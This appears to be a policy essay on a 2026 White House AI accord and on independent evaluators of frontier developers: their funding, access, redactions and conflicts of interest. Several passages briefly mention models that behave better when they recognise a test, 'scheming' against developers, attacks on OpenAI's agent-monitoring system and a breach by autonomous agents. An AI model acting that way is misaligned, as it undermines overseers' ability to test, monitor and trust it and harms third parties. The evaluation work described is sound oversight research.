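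Several signatories had political ties to the president. Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave a combined $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political committee aligned with Trump, according to federal records that The Straits Times cites. Neither this nor Huang's donation to the White House ballroom proves that money bought the agreement.

### "Morally binding"

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. He told reporters that he trusted companies to police themselves because frontier models were very complex and hard for outsiders to get into. But the accord requires outside assessment, and his administration had agreed in August to have officials review models before release. The complexity is a reason for the government to hire people who understand the technology, as it has done with nuclear reactors and aircraft.

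Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that the vice president also praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Huang argued that innovation and safety do not conflict, since companies develop technology for both. That is true of some safety work, such as keeping agents from hacking other companies, which customers want. But the argument doesn't apply to a delay that makes one developer lose its lead. Duball quotes Amodei saying at the same event that ways to address AI's "very real risks" were "still under discussion".

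Zuckerberg defended the text more modestly, as "a start" that the whole industry could accept. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) also calls the text "in many ways a positive step" towards self-regulation, but notes that other questions about governing frontier AI remain unanswered.

The case for the accord is stronger than its critics usually admit. Six competitors agreed on it within about a week of the state dinner, while Congress had been arguing over AI bills for more than a year. The accord calls for an outside assessment, which neither California's law nor New York's requires. The signatories also agreed that it may "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". They would find it harder to oppose codification after describing the same steps as critical to a safe future.

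The critics' best argument, made by Alex Pascal, who heads Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, is that developers make unsafe decisions because other people suffer the harm. He told NPR that only robust legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce that harm. Internal audits do little to change this incentive, since a board committee still answers to shareholders who profit from an early release. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". *Read the deal* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump promised on the same day that the government would not limit AI development.

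Liability may grow even without a new statute. OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face breach, in which the plaintiffs argue that the company can't escape responsibility because its agents acted autonomously. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". In a future negligence case, a plaintiff could cite the accord as evidence of what leading developers consider reasonable care. A court wouldn't have to accept it, but a company that had signed the accord and then skipped the outside assessment would find its conduct harder to defend.

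### After the signing

Trump said he was considering a board of about ten people to "watch over the whole enterprise." He also said he would name an official to oversee the agreement within days, after consulting the industry. It is unclear whether he ever set up the board. Its independence would have depended on whether he chose members from outside the companies and whether they could see audit reports that the accord doesn't require anyone to publish.

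It is unclear whether the accord led to the signatories' best-known safety decisions that autumn. On 28 September, the day before the signing, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. The next day its chief executive, Sam Altman, said on television that pacing progress sometimes meant "not training a model". Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model in November, but the accord doesn't require delays. Nvidia's new compliance programme concerns chip sales, which the accord doesn't cover.

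Better evidence would be the names of the outside assessors and board members, the dates of the first assessments, and a list of problems the companies then fixed. The accord has no deadline, so a company that hasn't yet hired an auditor can still call itself compliant. A company's silence also doesn't prove that it has done nothing.

The accord did not end the pressure for a law. On the day of the signing, Speaker Johnson told reporters that technical progress had "rendered obsolete" the proposals in an earlier report by the House's AI task force, and that consensus was elusive. By early December, after Democrats had won back Congress, members had put forward three proposals that would let the government block dangerous models. The election explains much of that change, so the new proposals are weak evidence of whether the accord had made a law less likely while Republicans controlled the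 House.

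## Outside evaluators: who chooses, pays and admits them

Six companies promised in the White House accord to have an outsider assess their safety controls, but each company picks its own assessor. Avani Desai, the chief executive of the audit firm Schellman, criticised the accord for not defining who counts as an independent assessor. Schellman sells such assessments, so a definition that required accreditation would probably bring it customers. Desai is still right about the text, which a company could satisfy by using a research non-profit, an accounting firm or a consultancy that earns money from the company's models.

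### Who checks frontier models

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, measures how well AI models work without human help and reviews developers' own risk assessments. It was part of the Alignment Research Center until December 2023. METR's *Updates* page lists pre-release tests of Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and reviews of several Anthropic Risk Reports. METR staff have also attacked the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their AI agents, and found new weaknesses at both companies. In the six months to August 2026, METR secured about $71 million in funding commitments.

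Apollo Research, based in London, looks for "scheming", in which a model covertly works against its developer. It also offers a monitoring product called Watcher. Among smaller specialist groups, SecureBio works on biological risks, Transluce builds tools for studying what AI agents do, and Redwood Research investigated the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

Commercial testers work under contract. Irregular, for example, tests models' hacking skills for leading developers and raised $80 million from investors in 2025. Audit firms such as Schellman are accredited, meaning another body checks their methods. Schellman certified Anthropic under ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard that the European Commission later judged unsuitable for the AI Act. Such a certificate covers how a company organises its work, and the public normally sees only the certificate.

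The British and US governments run their own evaluators, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Taxpayers fund both, so neither needs fees from developers, but both have needed developers' consent to test unreleased models. They don't need permission to test open-weight models that anyone can download. In September 2025, for example, CAISI published a critical evaluation of open-weight models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

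| Evaluator | Who pays | Access | Power to publish | What the developer can withhold or end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Donors; developers supply free model use | Unreleased models, internal data, staff interviews | Publishes its own conclusions | Can redact evidence and end access |
| Apollo Research | Grants and commercial work | Selected models, training records and staff | Publishes its own reports | Can ask for redactions and decline to confirm what staff said |
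| Commercial testers | The developer, as a client | Whatever the contract allows | Usually needs the client's consent | Sets the scope and can decline to renew |
| Accredited audit firms | The company they audit | Documents, records and interviews | The certificate is public, the findings usually aren't | Sets the scope and can change auditor |
| UK AISI | Taxpayers | By agreement, often before release | Publishes research, with limits on confidential details | Can decline or limit a test |
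| CAISI | Taxpayers | By agreement and under the August 2026 federal framework | Publishes little about unreleased American models | Can formally decline, at a political cost |

The British institute's position may have become less secure. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) notes that it is unclear whether the unpublished American framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, the institute could lose early access to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which are most of the important ones.

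### From testing a finished model to working inside the company

Outsiders used to test a model mostly in its final form, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists three problems with this. Some of the worst dangers may arise while a company uses a model internally, long before release. Many risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model. And a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave better than usual. The Hugging Face breach happened well before the final version existed, so no test of that version could have caught it.

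Apollo Research (2026) argues that evaluators need "white-box" access, which lets them examine a model's internal workings as well as its answers, to deal with models that recognise tests. A tester might suppress the model's internal signal that it is being tested and see whether its behaviour gets worse. This requires the model's weights or special tools, which developers rarely give to outsiders.

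*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei's September 2026 proposal that every frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The team would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine training as well as finished models. Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors regulators place inside banks and said Anthropic would give them this access whatever other developers did. Sam Altman made the same pledge for OpenAI on 12 September. Elon Musk, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Microsoft's Satya Nadella also called for embedding outside evaluators.

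The proposal suits the companies in some ways. A developer willing to slow down if its rivals do needs somebody to confirm that they have. Companies also find evaluators they invite easier to deal with than government inspectors. Neither motive makes the access less useful, but both give a developer reasons to prefer evaluators it can choose.

### The Forum's conditions and the companies' terms

Six days after Altman's pledge, the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of twelve evaluation groups, published an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Transluce, which founded and chairs the Forum, reports on its *Governance* page that more than 200 people eventually signed the letter, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. The letter's most precise conditions concern independence. Developers should not own or govern an evaluator or have other significant business with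 it. The evaluator should keep full editorial control, disclose its conflicts of interest and refuse any payment that depends on its findings.

Each developer should also admit several evaluators and let them publish their disagreements. Evaluators should be able to talk to the board directly and report unflattering findings without fear of lawsuits or lost funding. They should have the same access as highly privileged employees, except to customers' sensitive data.

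On 15 October, Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators need expertise, should hold no shares in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. It named METR, SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and said it was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment.

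OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms at length. The table compares the Forum's conditions with the two arrangements that have the most detailed public terms.

| Forum's condition | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Developer doesn't own or govern the evaluator | Met; METR is a separate non-profit | Met; Apollo is a separate organisation |
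| Redactions only for listed reasons and for a limited time | In METR's autumn study, Anthropic could redact any non-public information | OpenAI may ask to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| Evaluator can explain what is missing | Yes | Yes |
| Access like that of highly privileged employees | "Employee-like" access for six people | Selected models, training data, records and researchers |
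| Candid private talks with staff | About 15 interviews in the autumn study | Allowed, but with limits on publishing what staff say |
| Several evaluators | METR, SecureBio and Accenture | Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Security against being dropped | Donors pay METR, but Anthropic can end access | A pilot of four months |

The Forum bars a developer from owning its evaluator, while Anthropic bars an evaluator from owning shares in the developer. A sound policy needs both rules, because an evaluator with $1 million in Anthropic shares would lose money if its report lowered the share price.

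Accenture is the hardest case under the Forum's condition on other business. In December 2025 it announced a partnership with Anthropic, under which about 30,000 of its staff would train to use Claude and help clients adopt it. A critical report on Claude could reduce Accenture's sales. Unlike METR, Accenture has large teams experienced in auditing big organisations, and it might keep its evaluators apart from its sales staff. But a commercial partnership of that size is plainly "significant", so Anthropic's choice doesn't meet the Forum's standard.

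Goodfire is a similar case at OpenAI. It studies the inner workings of models, and its main audience will be OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz welcomes the help but thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. He also notes a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal is some evidence of independence, but Goodfire could receive another offer, so it still has a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI.

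OpenAI says the agreements fulfil its promises under the accord. Mowshowitz finds that plausible but argues that they fall short of Altman's September pledge, because evaluators get "some of the same" resources as employees, and these are selected for each task. METR, for example, will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. METR sets its own priorities within that run but can't choose to examine a different one.

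The rule on conversations at OpenAI could matter even more. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a team switched off a monitor for a weekend to save time. Apollo may publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, perhaps from logs. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI against hearsay and may protect the engineer from being identified. It also lets the company keep an embarrassing fact out of the report if the only evidence is what its staff remember.

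### What METR could and couldn't tell the public

METR's study of Anthropic is the best available test of such terms. METR sent the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time staff for just over eleven weeks, from August to October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment from Anthropic but had free use of its models. METR's staff examined data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use to find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

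METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for most of the speed-up, perhaps 80%. A doubling in the speed of AI progress is one of the tests for the research threshold in Anthropic's safety policy.

METR's separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found that those models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR had real editorial freedom, since it could publicly question whether Anthropic had passed a threshold.

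Readers can't check the reasoning, however. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for its main conclusions. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. The concern is reasonable, since a description of how a company trains its models faster would help its competitors do the same. But a company that is allowed to remove anything non-public doesn't have to show that a particular passage could speed up other developers.

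Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the missing evidence matters because researchers have no agreed rules for judging whether a model might escape human control. By contrast, when an accountant certifies a company's books, readers can rely on agreed rules for what counts as revenue. Cotra therefore thinks it is premature to speak of "verifying" and "auditing" models, and that open evidence would let researchers develop the standards they lack. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) similarly distinguishes access from useful results.

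A second evaluator with the same access could check METR's judgement without making Anthropic's secrets public. The Forum's condition on having several evaluators would serve that purpose only if their work overlaps. OpenAI's four evaluators each cover a different subject, so none is assigned to repeat another's work.

### Money and friendships in a small field

Gyges doubts that METR could be a meaningful check on Anthropic. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also considers METR understaffed and points out that Anthropic can revoke METR's authority at will.

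The staffing criticism is fair, because two and a half people are very few for a company of Anthropic's size. But METR's record suggests that even a small team can be useful. In March, METR reported weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring, and in November it publicly questioned whether the company's models had crossed a warning threshold. Outsiders learn more from this kind of check than they would otherwise know, though it can't make Anthropic act on the findings.

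Donations raise a less direct conflict. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) traces links between AI companies, charities associated with effective altruism (a movement that tries to do the most good with its money) and members of the Forum. The chief executive of Guidelight, one of the Forum's signatories, previously advised OpenAI on policy and worked for a philanthropic fund. A METR board member and former chief operating officer also advised Transluce when it was founded. Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if the companies were BP and Shell and the evaluators got their money from oil investors' foundations.

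Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that Redwood Research runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving and that the next wave of such funding depends on AI companies' stock market listings. Coefficient's main donors, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, made their fortune from Facebook, and Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. If a donor's wealth rises with Anthropic's share price, an evaluator's report criticizing the company could slightly reduce the money available for the evaluator's next report.

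Bak-Coleman anticipates the reply that donors have moved their shares into charitable vehicles. That removes personal profit, but the amount available for grants still depends on the shares' value. However, the comparison with oil leaves out a difference in motive. These donors began funding safety research because they feared the technology, and they would have less reason to donate if an evaluator found nothing wrong. Their money may bias evaluators towards catastrophic risks over discrimination or privacy as much as it biases them towards leniency.

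Under METR's conflict-of-interest policy, the test is whether a reasonable outsider who knew every detail would trust the assessment materially less. By that test, METR should be open about its ties, as it has been, and someone without such ties should sometimes repeat its work. Finding someone like that is difficult, because most people who understand frontier models learned about them at AI companies or among people close to those companies. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) accordingly lists credible oversight of auditors and rapid growth in their number among the conditions for a working system.

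### Lessons from Meta's Oversight Board

Evelyn Aswad (2026), a law professor who sits on Meta's Oversight Board, asks in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* whether Anthropic's approach to independent evaluation will create meaningful oversight. Meta created the Board in 2020 to review its decisions about what users may post. Nossel (2026), in *Tying Tech to the Mast*, draws on the Board's experience to assess what effective AI oversight would need. The comparison is useful because Meta, too, founded and pays for its own overseer.

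Meta can't take back the money it has given the Oversight Board, a protection no AI evaluator has. Carozza explains in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment to Oversight Board With Additional Funding* that Meta's latest contribution goes into an irrevocable trust and secures the Board's work through 2028. The protection is partial because Meta remains the trust's only contributor, as an article on Just Security points out. If the Board angered Meta in 2027, it could still operate through 2028 but might not receive funding after that.

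Other Board members propose minimum conditions for a similar AI body in *What AI Companies Can Learn From the Oversight Board*, published by Tech Policy Press. They want irrevocable funding, fixed and staggered terms, removal only for cause, and published decisions with reasons. They criticise Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust on these grounds, since its trustees serve one-year terms, its governing agreement is not public, and shareholders keep poorly understood powers to override it.

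Embedded evaluators would also fail most of these tests. Apollo has four months at OpenAI, and METR can stay at Anthropic only while Anthropic wants it there. If an evaluator had a fixed term of three years and could be removed only for a serious breach, such as leaking secrets, its host couldn't end the visit because of a bad report.

Meta also accepts the Board's rulings on individual posts as binding, though not its advice on general policy. No developer has offered an evaluator the equivalent power to block a model's release. The comparison is limited, because a mistaken ruling on a post can be corrected the next day, while a developer whose model was wrongly held back could lose months of its lead, and wrongly approving a model might do far more harm. Board members also have an interest in recommending bodies like their own, as they did again in the Oversight Board's open letter to AI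 companies, *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026).

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators depend on employees who will talk to them. On 9 October 2026, less than a month after Altman's pledge, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to the Associated Press, which reported both sides, OpenAI called their conduct a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

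The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests before safety. Korbak reported being told the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, all three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders can't settle who is right, because the messages to METR are not public. A company is entitled to control which of its secrets are shared, by whom and with whom, even when the recipient is a trusted partner. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for accessing public models and later probed METR's systems, although it believes they reached nothing sensitive. OpenAI also kept working with METR, which counts against the idea that it wanted to shut METR out. On 22 October, METR published the results of a three-week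 exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood attacked OpenAI's monitoring system, and the November agreement gave METR two further assessments.

Whoever was right, other engineers who are unsure which details they may share will now probably say less to evaluators or ask a manager first. The Forum's letter calls for protecting evaluators from retaliation but doesn't mention the staff who confide in them. California's SB 53 protects employees who report a catastrophic danger to state or federal authorities or to certain people inside the company, but it doesn't list private evaluators such as METR among the protected recipients.

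A written rule would help both sides. OpenAI could define in advance which systems and documents its safety staff may discuss with METR, and promise not to punish anyone who follows the rule. Mowshowitz reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the November conditions unacceptable.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Auditors in other industries also depend on the companies they check. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with a high potential to pollute had to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. The factory chose and paid the auditor, so an auditor who reported a violation risked losing a client. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan tested a remedy there in a two-year experiment with 473 factories, published in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

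They randomly assigned about half of the plants to a new system. A lottery chose each plant's auditor, and a central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee high enough to cover proper measurements. Independent technicians then repeated about a fifth of the readings, so an auditor who falsified five readings would have about a 33% chance (0.8^5) of escaping every re-check. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

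Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, a mixture of soot and dust, but the re-checks showed that 59% did. Auditors had reported many plants as just below the limit when they were well above it. Across all pollutants, they wrongly passed about 29% of readings. The new system cut false passes by about 80%, to roughly 6% of readings.

Plants with the new auditors then reduced their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations, a unit based on how much emissions vary between plants. The worst polluters made the largest cuts. The drop in emissions is the more important result because it shows that honest reports changed what plants did. Plants responded in part because the regulator could punish them and, in extreme cases, close them.

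The economists tested the lottery, the shared pool, the fee and the re-checks as one package, so the results can't show how much each contributed. A reform that copies only the pool might achieve much less.

### What carries over to AI

The conflict of interest carries over most clearly to audit firms and commercial testers, which developers choose and pay as the factories did. METR took no fee from Anthropic, so paying evaluators from a pool would change little in its case. But METR does need access from Anthropic, and a developer can withdraw access as easily as a factory could withdraw its fee. An equivalent reform would have to protect access as well as pay.

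Assigning evaluators by lottery works badly with so few participants. Khan counts about five frontier developers, and only a handful of groups can examine a frontier training run. If four evaluators had to cover five developers, at least one would have to take two companies and would learn the secrets of direct competitors. The lottery could also assign SecureBio's biologists to inspect a monitoring system for software agents. A regulator could draw within each speciality, but some specialities have only one or two suitable groups.

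Re-checks suit some AI evidence. For example, a second team could recount the misbehaviour in a random 5% of the agents' logs that METR had read. But re-checks are a poor test of judgements, because two honest evaluators could report very different numbers, whereas two competent technicians measuring the same chimney should roughly agree. METR's estimate of how much faster benchmark scores were rising, for instance, ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old rate, depending on how it did the analysis.

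Gujarat also had a legal limit for each pollutant. Without a similar limit, an evaluator can say that a risk is higher than the developer admits but not that the developer has broken a rule. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) offers a partial substitute. The developer states specific safety claims, and the evaluator tries to confirm or refute them. At OpenAI, for instance, Apollo will test the claim that models have not tried to subvert their developer during internal use. This method makes a report easier to interpret, but a developer's claims will be easier to confirm if they are modest than if they are ambitious.

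### Pooled money, assigned evaluators and a right of entry

Pooled funding is the easiest remedy to afford. If an evaluator costs $500,000 a year including overheads, a team of six at each of five developers would cost $15 million a year, which is less than 0.1% of Anthropic's quarterly revenue. But somebody has to control the pool, and if developers ran it jointly, the industry would still choose its examiners. A public levy would avoid this, but politicians could cut it. Qualified people are also scarcer than money. METR alone raised several times $15 million in six months, but developers can usually pay qualified people more than evaluation organizations can.

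If a regulator assigned evaluators, developers could not pick lenient ones. Leicht goes further in *Send Them In* and wants the government to permanently place a few people from an outside organisation inside each company, free to read logs and question executives. The important decisions, such as how to set up a training run, are made long before there is a product to test. If the government did the assessments itself, as Khan suggested and the SAFE AI Act would partly require, nobody would need to assign an outside evaluator.

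A regulator may also choose evaluators badly, or for political reasons. The Trump administration has kept its own review framework secret, so the public could not tell whether it assigned a strict evaluator to a company that had criticised the president and a mild one to a donor. Publishing each assignment and the reasons for it would reduce that risk. Inspectors who stay too long can become friends with the people they inspect. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose resident inspectors are a model for embedding evaluators, normally moves them to another plant within seven years.

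A legal right of access would prevent a developer from ending an awkward investigation. According to News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), California and dozens of countries want compulsory AI audits. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes graded "assurance levels" to show how much an audit can establish. It proposes the lowest level as a baseline for all frontier developers and the next as a near-term goal for the most advanced. Miles Brundage, who left OpenAI and founded a non-profit to promote such audits, argues that they should examine whole companies as well as individual models (Rozenshtein and Brundage, *Why AI Needs Independent Auditors, with Miles Brundage*, 2026).

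Every additional person with access gives thieves another possible route to a model's weights, so a right of entry needs strict security rules and penalties for leaks. In *Independent Evaluations*, NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, raised another objection, that companies may examine themselves less honestly if they expect outsiders to read everything, because a frank internal memo can become evidence against them. The agency still concluded that self-assessment was unlikely to be enough. Bank supervisors, whom Amodei cites as a precedent, protect candour by keeping most of their findings confidential. Evaluators who followed that practice at Anthropic would have a stronger right to see its records than METR has now, but they would tell the public less than METR does.
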